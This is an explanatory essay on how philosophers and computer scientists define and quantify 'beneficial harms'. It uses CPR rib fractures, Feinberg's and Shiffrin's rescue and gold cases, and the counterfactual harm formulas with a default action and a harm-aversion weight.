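# Beneficial harms, and how numerical measures of harm trade harm against benefit

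## What it means to measure harm, and why a broken rib is a problem

A beneficial harm is a setback that a person suffers from an act that leaves them better off overall. Chest compressions can cause one. When someone's heart stops, a bystander or paramedic pushes down hard on the breastbone to keep blood moving to the brain until the heart can start again. The chest has to go down by at least 5 centimetres, which often breaks ribs. A patient who wakes up with a cracked rib was injured by someone who may have saved their life. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough to put a number on it, and their definitions give different results for this patient.

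A numerical measure of harm is useful in practice because a doctor or an ethics committee often needs to know how large a harm is, as well as whether there is one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) add in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that autonomous systems such as self-driving cars have no informal understanding of harm, so their designers need a formal definition.

### How often ribs break, and how often patients live

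The injury is common. *Rib fractures and other injuries after cardiopulmonary resuscitation for non-traumatic cardiac arrest* (Van Wijck, Prins and colleagues, 2024) pooled 60 studies with 12,110 patients and found a rate of 55%. Many of those studies relied on autopsies, so the figure leans towards people who died. The rate seems similar among patients whose hearts restarted. *Rib fractures after chest compressions for cardiac arrest* (Hemery-Allier, Bougouin and colleagues, 2025) examined early chest scans of 233 patients who had reached intensive care in a coma, and 116 of them (49.8%) had at least one broken rib. But doctors had scanned only about one in nine of the comatose patients and had no standard rule for choosing whom to scan.

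The benefit is harder to measure. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is an emergency procedure based on chest compressions. CARES (2026), a national US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital, reports that 12.9% of patients who received CPR from a bystander in 2025 survived to leave hospital, compared with 7.7% of those who did not. These figures exclude arrests in nursing homes and healthcare facilities. The registry covers people whom emergency crews tried to resuscitate, so most of the second group also received compressions, but later. The groups differ in other ways too. For example, CARES reports that bystanders started CPR in 50.6% of the arrests they witnessed and 36.0% of unwitnessed ones, and patients whose collapse somebody saw do much better in any case.

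Comparing only witnessed arrests removes that difference. In a preliminary analysis of 198,869 witnessed arrests, the chance of survival was 81% greater with CPR in the first two minutes than with no bystander CPR (American Heart Association, *CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival*, 2024). There was no gain when CPR began after ten minutes. Early compressions therefore very probably save lives, and they break ribs about half the time.

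### Putting numbers on the outcomes

Utility is a number for how well off a person is in an outcome. In the rib case, being dead has a utility of 0, being alive with a broken rib has 0.9, and being alive and unhurt has 1.

These values are stipulations, and 0.9 is too low to be realistic. In standard decision theory, it would mean that a patient is indifferent between a certain broken rib and a gamble with a 10% chance of death and a 90% chance of no injury. Hardly anyone would take that gamble to spare a rib. The gap of 0.1 simply makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A single number also lumps together injuries ranging from one undisplaced fracture to a life-threatening collapsed lung. Hemery-Allier and colleagues studied patients' scans and found that 18% of those with three or more broken ribs had a good functional outcome after 90 days, compared with 35% of the rest. Some of that difference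 may come from frailer patients and harder resuscitations, although it remained after they adjusted for the severity of the arrest and for other illnesses.

When the outcome is uncertain, the usual summary is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose compressions revive one patient in ten, always with a broken rib, and every patient dies without compressions. The expected value is then 0.09 for compressing and 0 for standing by.

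A measure of harm also needs a baseline, meaning whatever the actual outcome is compared with. A utility of 0.9 is a loss compared with 1 and a large gain compared with 0. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, sort accounts of harm by how they handle this. Historical accounts compare a person's condition with how they were before the act, and counterfactual accounts compare it with how they would have been without the act. Noncomparative accounts treat certain states, such as pain or bodily damage, as harmful in themselves, without any comparison.

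A broken rib is a harm on a noncomparative account, because it is bodily damage. On a historical account, whether it is a harm depends on which earlier moment we compare with. The patient is worse off than an hour before the collapse, but better off than in the seconds before the first compression, when their heart had stopped.

DeGrazia and Millum reject both historical and noncomparative accounts of harm. Their counterexample to historical accounts is a sick child whose pharmacist carelessly supplies only part of the prescribed dose. The child improves, but less than she would have on the full dose, so the error seems to have harmed her even though she is better off than before. Their main objection to noncomparative accounts is that death is ordinarily a serious harm to the person who dies, but it does not put her in a bad state because, they argue, there is no longer a person to be in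 any state. A measure that could not count death as a loss would be of little use for judging resuscitation.

### The counterfactual comparative account

The remaining option is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carlson (2018) gives the standard statement in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*. An act harms a person overall if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits them overall if and only if they would have been worse off without it. Even the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who attacks counterfactual accounts in a new paper, calls them dominant in the abstract printed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

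The account applies easily to death, because it compares a life that ended with the longer life the person would have had. It also measures each harm as the difference between the two utilities. If the patient would have died without compressions, their utility is 0.9 instead of 0, so they gain 0.9 and the overall harm is zero.

Most defenders of the account explain the harm of the broken rib by separating overall harm from component harm, which philosophers usually call pro tanto harm. A component harm makes a person worse off in one respect, whatever happens in the others. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the example of life-saving surgery. The operation benefits the patient overall, but its invasiveness is still bad for them, which gives doctors a reason to develop an equally effective treatment that involves less cutting. On this view, an act is harmful overall when its component harms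 outweigh its component benefits. In the rib case, survival is a benefit of 1 and the fracture a harm of 0.1, which again leaves a net benefit of 0.9, but the harm is now recorded separately, so a decision rule can use it.

The counterfactual account has a well-known problem with cases in which the victim would otherwise have suffered something worse. Carlson imagines a man who punches another and breaks his nose, when the victim would otherwise have been hit in the face with a baseball bat. The punch is a benefit under the counterfactual comparison, which many people find absurd. DeGrazia and Millum accept such verdicts because their definition is meant to pick out what matters for ethics and need not follow every ordinary use of the word "harm". Hanna concedes less and classes such events as component harms. For cases where one attacker would freely have done something worse, he changes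 the comparison to one in which the attacker does not try to hurt the victim at all.

Carlson has another objection, which matters more for anyone who wants to use harm as a number in decisions. A player can throw at either of two dartboards. Hitting the first wins $1,000, and hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200. Hitting the second wins $100, and missing it wins nothing. If the player hits the first board, they would otherwise have hit the ring, but if they hit the second, they would otherwise have missed everything. The account then counts the $1,000 win as a harm and the $100 win as a benefit, yet the player has no reason to prefer the $100. The problem arises because the account gives each act its own baseline. One possible remedy is to use the same baseline for every act, and the formal measures of harm do this by fixing either a default action, such as giving no treatment, or a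 default level of well-being.

### Working out what would have happened

Any counterfactual measure depends on facts that nobody observes, because a patient has one potential outcome for each available act and only one of them occurs. Here, the potential outcomes are what would happen to the patient with compressions and what would happen without them.

A causal model is a way of working out what would have happened without the chest compressions. Its variables are the features of the situation that could have been different, such as whether anyone compresses the chest, whether a rib breaks and whether the heart restarts, along with background facts such as the strength of the bones and the reason the heart stopped. Its equations determine the values of some variables from the values of others. For example, under one equation a rib might break if somebody compresses the chest and the bones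 are brittle. To make a what-if change, the modeller sets "compressions" to "no", keeps the background facts and all the other equations as they were, and works through the equations again.

For a patient with brittle ribs whose heart only immediate compressions could have saved, the what-if change gives intact ribs and death, a utility of 0. A second patient has equally brittle ribs, and their scans may be identical to the first patient's, but an ambulance crew would have restarted their heart with an electric shock a few minutes later, with no lasting damage. For this patient, the what-if change gives a utility of 1. The compressions lowered their utility by 0.1 and brought no benefit, so on the counterfactual comparative account the bystander harmed them overall.

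Beckers and colleagues build their definition on models of this sort. They combine everything that matters about the result into a single outcome variable, assign a utility to each of its values, and allow what-if changes only to the outcome as a whole. This connects harm to ordinary decision theory. It also means that a broken rib affects the calculation only through the utility of the whole outcome, so the model compares that utility, 0.9, with the utility of some alternative and does not count the fracture separately.

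### Three ways to combine harm and benefit

Even if the facts are settled and compressions are the patient's only chance, we still have to decide how to weigh the harm against the benefit.

The simplest rule subtracts harm from benefit, so that a unit of harm cancels a unit of benefit. A more cautious rule gives harm extra weight, called harm aversion, or lambda in the formal work. With a harm aversion of 1, each unit of harm counts double, so it takes more than two units of benefit to outweigh it. The strictest rule gives harm lexical priority, which means that no amount of benefit can make up for any additional harm. Benefits then matter only when choosing between equally harmful acts.

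These rules give different recommendations in the rib case depending on which notion of harm they use. The table compares compressing the chest with standing by, which scores zero.

| Rule | Component harm counts (benefit 1, harm 0.1) | Only overall harm counts (benefit 0.9, harm 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract harm from benefit | 0.9: compress | 0.9: compress |
| Count harm double | 0.8: compress | 0.9: compress |
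| Put harm first | Do not compress | Compress |

If only overall harm counts, the rules all give the same result for this patient, because there is no harm to weigh. If the fracture counts separately, giving harm extra weight makes little difference until the weight is extreme. Each unit of harm would have to count ten times before the bystander had no reason to act. Under lexical priority, the bystander would let the patient die to avoid breaking a rib. A defender of that rule has to say that the fracture is not the relevant kind of harm or make an exception for it.

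Defining harm and weighing it are separate tasks, and some disputes confuse them. Hanna discusses the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's complaint that the counterfactual account fails to capture how our reasons not to harm seem stronger than our reasons to benefit. He replies that a definition of harm need not settle its moral weight, which may depend on further theories, such as theories of rights and desert. DeGrazia and Millum hold that if an act will harm someone, that is a reason against it, but one that sufficiently important reasons on the other side can outweigh. Their view is hard to reconcile with lexical priority. Hanna notes, however, that many philosophers think John Stuart Mill's principle that liberty ends where harm to others begins implies something stronger, perhaps that reasons against harming are overriding.

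No single kind of evidence bears on all of these questions. Imagined cases can test whether a definition fits considered judgement, such as whether the broken rib is still a harm once the patient is safe, but they reveal little about amounts. Formal definitions give the amount of harm relative to a chosen baseline, but the choice of baseline has to be defended on other grounds. Proofs and arguments can show that a rule that looks sensible for one patient goes wrong when applied to gambles or large populations, if one accepts their premises. Trials and population data can estimate how often an act saves or injures people in a group. Because only one potential outcome is observed for each patient, such data usually cannot identify the individuals who would have done better without treatment, and at best put limits on how many there are. Experiments can measure how much extra weight people and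 language models give to harm when they choose, but not how much they should give it.

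## Imagined cases: is an outweighed harm still a harm?

Philosophers usually use the example of a broken arm. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, imagined a rescuer who can save someone's life only by breaking that person's arm. In a common version, the person is drowning, and the rescuer breaks their arm while pulling them out.

Feinberg's *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986) discusses lawsuits in which a child with a serious congenital condition seeks damages from the people responsible for bringing them into existence. Feinberg compared making parents or doctors pay for the child's burdens with making the rescuer pay for the broken arm. He argued that the rescuer should not have to pay because the benefit of the rescue outweighed the injury, so the injury was not really a harm.

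This verdict follows from his definition, which applies a version of the counterfactual comparative account to a person's interests. On the scale used for the broken rib, the rescuer causes a gain of 0.9 and no harm.

### Permissible acts that do harm

The rescuer clearly did nothing wrong, but that does not show that the rescuer did no harm. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, separates the two claims. A surgeon cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove a swollen appendix. The cut causes pain, but without the operation the patient would suffer worse pain and soon die. Harman argues that it is obvious only that the surgeon may operate. One explanation is that the surgeon does no harm. Harman prefers the explanation that the surgeon harms the patient by damaging their body, which is a reason against operating, but that there is a stronger reason against leaving the patient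 to die. The two reasons are easy to compare because both concern harm to the same person.

Under both explanations, the operation should be done, so it doesn't help us choose between them, and neither does Feinberg's rescue. A better test would be an act that still seems wrong even though its benefit outweighs the injury.

### Gold from the air

Seana Shiffrin offered such a case in her 1999 reply to Feinberg, *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*. She holds that the rescuer does harm the swimmer, but that the harm is justified because it prevents a greater one. In her view, harms are conditions such as pain, disability, broken limbs and death, while benefits such as wealth, pleasure and extra knowledge are a separate category. A pure benefit is one that does not come from preventing or removing a harm.

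Shiffrin's central claim is that we may generally cause someone a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, even when we cannot ask them first, but may not generally cause the same harm to give them a pure benefit. Lecture notes on her paper, published by MIT OpenCourseWare for a 2012 philosophy of law course, illustrate the claim with two cases. It is permissible to burn a man's arm without his consent to keep his face from burning, but it is much less clear that it is permissible to do so to make his face staggeringly attractive.

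Shiffrin's best-known case involves two men called Wealthy and Unlucky. Wealthy wants to give away some of his fortune but can only do so by dropping gold from the air. A piece hits Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky keeps the gold, which he would not have received if it had missed him, and is better off overall. Shiffrin concludes that Wealthy still harmed him, needed his consent and owes him compensation. She thinks this holds even if the chance of hitting anyone was very low.

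Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, adds that if someone gives a patient a benefit by harming them without consent, the patient may be glad of it, all things considered, and still seem entitled to compensation for the harm. But if a rescuer injures a patient while saving them from something worse, the patient could not reasonably demand compensation.

The gold case is a poor thought experiment, partly because falling gold can kill. Most people would refuse to run that risk for money, and Wealthy would deserve criticism for imposing it even if he hit nobody. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise this problem and also suggest that money and bodily injury may be so different in kind that there is no fact about whether Unlucky came out ahead. In that case, he did not suffer a beneficial harm. The pair of burns avoids the risk of death, but comparing beauty with a burned arm is no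 easier than comparing money with an injury.

Consent is a more serious confounder. Almost anyone would agree to a broken arm to avoid drowning, so the rescuer can presume agreement, but Wealthy cannot. Shiffrin replies that the cases differ even if consent is equally likely in both, and that consent to benefits is harder to predict because their value depends more on personal taste. If only the second reply held, a decision-maker could estimate whether the person would agree without sorting effects into harms and benefits, so her argument depends on the first. Suppose a surgeon knew that an unconscious patient would gladly accept a broken arm for a fortune. It is far from obvious that breaking the arm would wrong this patient, so consent probably explains much of the original reaction.

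Shiffrin also describes a weaker version of her claim that is easier to defend. In this version, a pure benefit might justify a harm, but only if the benefit is larger than the averted harm that would justify it, or if the benefactor has a good motive and accepts liability for the injury. Wealthy may then drop the gold, provided he pays compensation for the injured arm.

### Does compensation show that there was a harm?

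Feinberg and Shiffrin both treat compensation as evidence of whether someone was harmed. Feinberg infers that there was no harm because the rescuer owes nothing, and Shiffrin takes Unlucky's claim to compensation as a sign that there was. Two cases in Rodin's *Justifying Harm* cast doubt on both inferences. In one, someone justifiably harms a villain, and nobody owes the villain an apology or compensation. In the other, a rescuer bruises an innocent bystander's ribs, and the bystander does have a claim. The villain's case shows that a person can be harmed without having a claim to compensation. The two cases differ in that somebody infringed the bystander's rights but not the villain's, so Wealthy's debt might be for infringing Unlucky's rights rather than for harming Unlucky.

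In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that harm should be defined by comparison with the person's earlier condition, but that courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrong. If he is right, even the correct amount of damages can differ from the size of the harm.

In 2021, an English court considered a real case of this kind, in which Evie Toombes, who has spina bifida, sued her mother's doctor for failing to advise her mother to take folic acid and postpone conception. The doctor disputed her account, but the judge accepted it and found him liable. Toombes's own lawyer conceded that a later conception would have produced a genetically different child. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, points out that she has a life well worth living and owes it to the alleged negligence. He thinks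 the doctor acted wrongly because a better-off child could have existed instead, but he argues that the judge did not explain why this entitles Toombes to damages. The ruling shows that a court may compensate someone who is not worse off, without showing that a harm justified the award.

Shiffrin accepts the much broader conclusion that all parents are in some degree liable for the burdens they impose on their children without consent. She thinks this helps explain why the law can make parents pay child support. The obvious reply, given in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, is that we may be more confident that ordinary parents do not owe their children damages than we are in any premise of the argument.

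### Are harms and benefits mirror images?

In her 2012 paper, Shiffrin criticizes the usual view of harm and benefit as movements in opposite directions along one line. On that view, someone whose utility drops from 422 to 421 is harmed, while someone whose utility rises from −5 to 0 benefits. Yet preventing and relieving harm generally seems to matter more than providing benefits of a similar size, and often more than providing larger ones. Shiffrin asks why moving down the line should matter more than moving the same distance up it, especially if two people end at the same point.

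Shiffrin uses a billionaire to show that the usual account also misidentifies harms. If any setback is a harm, a billionaire who loses some money is harmed. Counting only people who fall below some minimum level of welfare avoids this result, but it implies that a billionaire who breaks a leg and stays above the minimum is unharmed, which is even harder to believe. She instead proposes that a harm is a condition that cuts a person's will off from their own experience, life or circumstances. Pain intrudes on people whether they want it or not, and a serious injury stops them from doing what they choose, whereas losing a little money usually does neither.

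A defender of the single line can reply by choosing a reference point on it and giving losses more weight than gains. Psychologists use this weighting to describe loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes sketch it as an S-shaped curve that is steeper for losses. This produces an asymmetry without two separate lists, but it leaves open whether the asymmetry is a moral truth or just a fact about human psychology.

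But the extra weight applies only to net losses. Unlucky ends up better off than he started, so his outcome is a gain on the curve, however steep the curve is for losses. To give his broken arm any extra weight, we would have to count it separately from the gold. Loss aversion can therefore explain why a net loss matters more than a net gain, but it cannot explain what is troubling about the gold case.

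Bradley (2012) argues in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* that a general moral difference between harming and benefiting is difficult to defend. Shiffrin's own claim is fairly modest, since she does not say that it is always wrong to pursue a benefit when we could be relieving a harm. She also concedes that the idea of comparably sized harms and benefits is obscure. This is a problem for numerical measures, because we need a way to tell when a harm and a benefit are equal before we can say that the harm matters more.

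### When the victim is better off and the act is still wrong

Harman describes a man whom the Nazis imprison in a concentration camp, where he suffers terribly. The experience deepens his character and his understanding of life so much that his life as a whole goes better than it would have otherwise, and he does not wish it had never happened. On the counterfactual comparative account, the imprisonment did him no overall harm. It was still plainly wrong, and Harman thinks what the man went through is part of the reason.

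She concludes that benefits can outweigh harms in two senses. The prisoner's benefits are larger than his harms, so he is better off, but they do not give anyone a sufficient reason to cause the harms. In the appendix case, the benefit of surgery outweighs the harm of the cut in both senses, because the surgery averts a worse harm of the same type. A benefit that merely accompanies a harm does much less to justify it.

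One objection is that the imprisonment was wrong because the man did not consent. Harman agrees that the lack of consent matters but insists that the awfulness of the experience matters too. Her answer looks right if we compare two prisoners who did not consent and who end up equally better off overall, one after years of starvation and beatings and the other after years of confinement alone. The first man's captors surely did something worse. Overall harm is zero in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

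Another objection is that the Nazis neither foresaw nor intended the good effects. Harman replies that imprisoning him would have been impermissible even if they had foreseen everything and acted from a perverse wish to improve his life. She admits to being puzzled that it is sometimes permissible for armies to put soldiers through brutal boot camps and for parents to bring up children harshly, apparently because the soldiers and children benefit. She does not explain what makes these cases different.

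Harman offers a sufficient condition for harm rather than a full definition. On her account, an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if it also benefits them. If someone insists that harm must involve a comparison, she suggests comparing the person's state with life in a healthy body. Because a healthy life includes a normal lifespan, this comparison also lets her answer the objection that noncomparative accounts cannot explain why death is a harm. Shiffrin objects that many harms do not affect health, and that a good theory should explain what they have in common with injuries and diseases.

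Even if Harman is right, we can still use "harm" in the overall sense. She notes that the medical maxim "First, do no harm" uses the word that way; no surgeon could follow the maxim if it referred to component harms.

### The case for counting only overall harm

DeGrazia and Millum accept the counterfactual account of harm. They imagine an unconscious man, Suraj, who will lose a leg unless a surgeon removes his infected toe. They say the surgeon should operate because Suraj will otherwise be much worse off, and that calling the toe's removal a harm adds nothing to the analysis.

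Shiffrin thinks it is useful to call an amputation a harm even when the surgeon acts rightly. We have strong reasons to relieve the patient's pain and provide an artificial leg, and the surgeon needed a justification for removing the original. But DeGrazia and Millum can explain the same reasons without calling the amputation a harm. A patient with pain relief and an artificial leg is better off than one without them, and a patient who keeps the toe and is cured by a drug is better off than one who loses it. We can therefore recommend the gentler treatment just by comparing the patient's overall well-being under each available option.

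This reply works well when one person bears all the effects, has agreed or would agree, and gains by avoiding something worse. Most of medicine meets these conditions. The reply does not help with the two prisoners, because looking only at how much better off each man ended up leaves out the difference in how they were treated.

Ben Bradley went further in another 2012 paper, *Doing Away with Harm*, and proposed that moral theory should drop the concept. Feit (2023), in *Bad Things*, sets out the seven conditions that Bradley wants an account of harm to meet:

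- It should fit our judgements about cases.
- It should not assume a particular theory of well-being.
- It should allow for harmful events that are not human actions, such as hurricanes, and for different kinds of victim.
- It should not assume that harming is wrong.
- It should identify something that all harms share.
- It should make harm worth avoiding for one's own sake.
- It should make harm the kind of thing that moral restrictions could sensibly forbid.

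Bradley thinks the counterfactual account does well on most of these but fails the first. The account implies that there is no harm when something equally bad would have happened anyway, and that failing to give someone a present is a harm.

A designer of numerical measures could give up the word "harm" more easily than a moral philosopher could. The designer could record how much pain an act causes, how much worse off it leaves someone overall and whether the person agreed, without adding these up into something called harm. The designer would still have to decide which of these quantities should count against an act. The word would be harder to give up elsewhere. *Some Acts Really Harm*, which defends the standard account against another sceptic, Norcross, lists the medical maxim "do no harm" and Mill's harm principle among the rules that rely on the concept.

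### Feit's account of component harm

Feit defends the counterfactual account and keeps both kinds of harm. He describes Feinberg's rescue as a component harm but a benefit all things considered, that is, counting every effect over the person's lifetime. A simple version of his view uses the familiar test of whether the event left the person worse off in some respect. Matthew Hanser, who proposed this wording but rejects counterfactual accounts, gives the example of a soldier whose foot injury in combat, the loss of the foot, takes him off the battlefield before he can suffer worse ones.

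Bradley objects that this wording forces us to accept that well-being has several components, so someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter could not use it. Feit doubts this. He imagines a joke so funny that he laughs until his chest hurts. He feels more pleasure than pain, both at once, so the joke benefits him overall but also does him a component harm, even if only pleasure and pain matter. For a fuller account, he would replace talk of "respects" with talk of types of good and bad states.

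The rescue case is complicated because the swimmer would have died without the rescuer, and it is odd to say that a dead person is better off in any respect. Feit holds, controversially, that the dead have a well-being level of zero. On that view, the rescued swimmer is worse off in one respect, because the swimmer is in some pain and would have been in none if dead. Anyone who thinks that the dead have no level of well-being needs to compare the fracture with something else, such as the healthy body that Harman uses.

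Backup causes are a bigger problem. Suppose Bob breaks Feit's kneecap, but Peter would have broken it in the same way at the same moment if Bob had not. Feit would have been no better off in any respect without Bob's act, so the act is not even a component harm. Feit solves this by saying that Bob and Peter harm him together, although neither harms him alone. A measure based on this idea would have to assign some harms to groups of events. Harman's condition is simpler to apply here, because Bob caused bodily damage and what Peter would have done does not matter.

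Erik Carlson, whose dartboard case makes a similar point, joined Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg in 2021 in arguing that the counterfactual account lets a harm be better for someone than a benefit. Feit replied in 2022, and in his book *Bad Things* he uses the idea of joint harm to answer them. *Plural Harm: Plural Problems*, by the same three critics, argues that the version of this idea Feit published in 2015 fails. Feit describes the version in the book as substantially different, so their criticism may not apply to all of it.

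### What a measure has to keep on record

The table puts the rescue and the gold on the same scale, under the assumption that the gold is worth as much to Unlucky as survival is to the swimmer and that the two arm injuries are equally bad.

| | Swimmer | Unlucky |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without the act | 0 | 1 |
| Utility with the act | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Overall gain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Component harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
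| Source of the benefit | Death averted | Wealth gained |

A measure that records only the overall gain cannot distinguish the two acts. That is acceptable if consent and the risk of death explain the whole difference between them, which the gold case alone does not rule out. The case of the two prisoners is better evidence that a measure must still record the harm, because their suffering differs although consent and overall gain are equal.

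Recording the fracture separately is not enough to capture Shiffrin's distinction, because the fracture is 0.1 in both columns. The measure also has to record whether the benefit consists in averting a harm, which can change what a decision rule recommends. The rule that put harm first ruled out compressing the patient's chest because it counted survival as a benefit. If death counts as a harm of 1, compressing causes a harm of 0.1 but prevents a much larger one, so the same rule recommends it.

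If a measure records component harms, their total depends on how it divides up a person's well-being. Suppose that Feit's joke brings someone three units of pleasure and one of pain. The joke does one unit of harm if the measure has separate entries for pleasure and pain, but none if it has a single entry for how the person feels. The overall gain is two units either way. Designers who want to give component harms extra weight therefore have to justify their list of entries as well as the weight.

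A recorded harm also doesn't have to affect every choice. Shiffrin cites a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which one of two people will lose a leg to a runaway trolley, and we must choose which. One of them would also get a sore throat. A sore throat is a harm, and normally a reason not to do something, but it seems irrelevant to deciding who should lose a leg.

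## Harm measured against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual comparative account into a quantity that a computer can calculate. Their main change is to use a single default action as the baseline for every available act. Whoever is asking about harm has to choose this default. For a new medicine, it might be a placebo. For a claim of medical negligence, it might be the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend.

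Measuring both throws against the same default removes Carlson's problem with the two dartboards, which arose because each throw had its own baseline. If the default is not throwing, winning $1,000 is a benefit of $1,000, winning $100 is a benefit of $100, and neither is a harm.

### Building the formula

Suppose we know everything about a patient, including how they would have fared under the default action. Then:

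harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

benefit = max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

The "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so a treatment that leaves the patient better off has zero harm rather than negative harm. For any one patient, at least one of the two quantities is zero.

In reality, nobody observes what would have happened under the default, so we have to work with probabilities. The actual outcome is useful evidence here. If a patient dies after taking a drug that kills only people with a certain allergy, the patient must have had the allergy, and this may affect how likely they were to survive without the drug. In a causal model, the modeller uses the actual outcome to revise the probabilities of the background facts, sets the act to the default, and works through the equations again. This gives a probability for each outcome that the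 patient might have had. The harm of act a, after outcome y, is the average loss across those outcomes:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max(0, U(d, y′) − U(a, y))

Here d is the default action, U is the person's utility and y′ is an outcome they might have had under the default. P(y′ | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given that act a in fact led to y. The sum runs over every possible y′. The formula for benefit, b(a, y), is the same except that the two utilities inside the "max" change places. Both formulas depend on what we knew about the person beforehand, such as their medical history.

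This measures harm once the outcome is known. Someone who has not yet acted needs the expected harm, which is the average of h(a, y) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The formula sets gains to zero before averaging, so one patient's gain cannot offset another's loss. If a drug saves one person and kills another who would have lived, the average change in survival is zero, but the expected harm is positive.

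### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore raise survival from 50% to 80%.

In the causal model, three independent facts about a patient determine what will happen. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. The default action is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. For every 100 patients, the model gives the following numbers.

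| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. The hindsight formula gives the same expected harm for Treatment 2. When a patient dies after Treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because half of the allergic patients would have recovered on their own. One patient in five dies this way, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

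Richens and colleagues state that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 because it never harms anyone, but cite no evidence about what doctors do. The preference is plausible, but a doctor could also have it for a less admirable reason, such as fear of being blamed for the deaths.

The formula counts the ten patients who die with or without Treatment 2 as unharmed, because the disease would have killed them if the allergic reaction had not. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count such deaths as harm, and their analysis gives different figures for both treatments.

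The harm of Treatment 2 also depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only people whom the disease would have killed were allergic, Treatment 2 would save 30 patients in 100 and harm none, just like Treatment 1. If only robust people were allergic, it would save 50 and harm 20. The survival rate is 80% in all three cases.

### Benefit minus harm is the change in expected utility

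*Counterfactual harm* proves in its first theorem that an act's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the act's expected utility minus the default action's expected utility.

To prove this, let u be a patient's utility after the act and v their utility under the default. If u ≥ v, the benefit is u − v and the harm is 0. If u < v, the benefit is 0 and the harm is v − u. In both cases, benefit minus harm is u − v. The average benefit minus the average harm over all patients is therefore the average of u minus the average of v.

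Both treatments pass this check, since 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2 both equal 0.3, the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Beckers and colleagues point out that the theorem generalizes the familiar fact that, when patients either survive or die, a treatment's average effect on survival is the share of patients it saves minus the share it kills.

The last step of the proof shows why harm is so much harder to estimate than average effects. We can calculate the averages of u and v from how treated and untreated groups fare, but to calculate harm we also need to know which u belongs with which v. Each pair consists of two potential outcomes of the same person, and we can observe only one of them.

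The theorem also shows that anyone who maximizes expected utility already uses the simplest rule for combining harm and benefit, in which one unit of benefit cancels one unit of harm. Such a person has no reason to prefer Treatment 1.

### Giving harm extra weight

To break the tie, Richens and colleagues replace utility with what they call harm-penalized utility:

V = U − λh

Lambda (λ) is the harm aversion. At zero, the formula reduces to ordinary utility. A negative lambda would describe someone who seeks out harm for its own sake. Since the default action does no harm compared with itself, the theorem gives the advantage of any other act over the default:

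expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher with even a slight aversion to harm. If only Treatment 2 is available, it is better than leaving patients untreated, which scores 0.5, as long as λ is below 3. When λ is 3, a unit of harm counts four times as much as a unit of benefit. Treatment 2's benefit is four times its harm, so the two cancel out and it scores the same as no treatment.

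Beckers and colleagues object in *Quantifying Harm* that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so the measure would favour leaving patients untreated over giving them Treatment 2. That is right if the doctor only wants to minimize harm. But Richens and colleagues trade harm against benefit, and with these numbers their rule recommends Treatment 2 unless lambda is above 3. The objection is a good reason not to use the measure by itself and to be cautious about large values of lambda. Richens and colleagues use values as high as 100 when they apply the rule to doses of an antipsychotic drug.

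### Who chooses the default?

In their earlier paper, Beckers and colleagues raised the related worry that performing the default action can never count as harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine to which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient. Yet if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the measured harm is zero.

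Richens and colleagues reply that no act can be worse than itself, and that the default is only a point of comparison, so calling an act the default does not mean that it is harmless or morally right. A drug trial that compared a medicine with itself would also find no effect, but that would not show that the medicine does nothing. When people ask whether a medicine harmed a patient, they usually want a comparison with not taking it, so the default should be not treating the patient, even if guidelines recommend the medicine.

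This is a fair reply, but it means that much of the moral judgement goes into choosing the default, before anyone calculates the harm. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who has a duty to give Treatment 1 but gives nothing, and a bystander who has no such duty and also gives nothing. The patient has the same illness in both cases, and dies. For the doctor, the natural default is Treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of the patients who die without treatment, so the harm is 0.6. For the bystander, the default is to do nothing, so the harm is 0. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about who had a duty to help, so we cannot use the measure to find out who had that duty.

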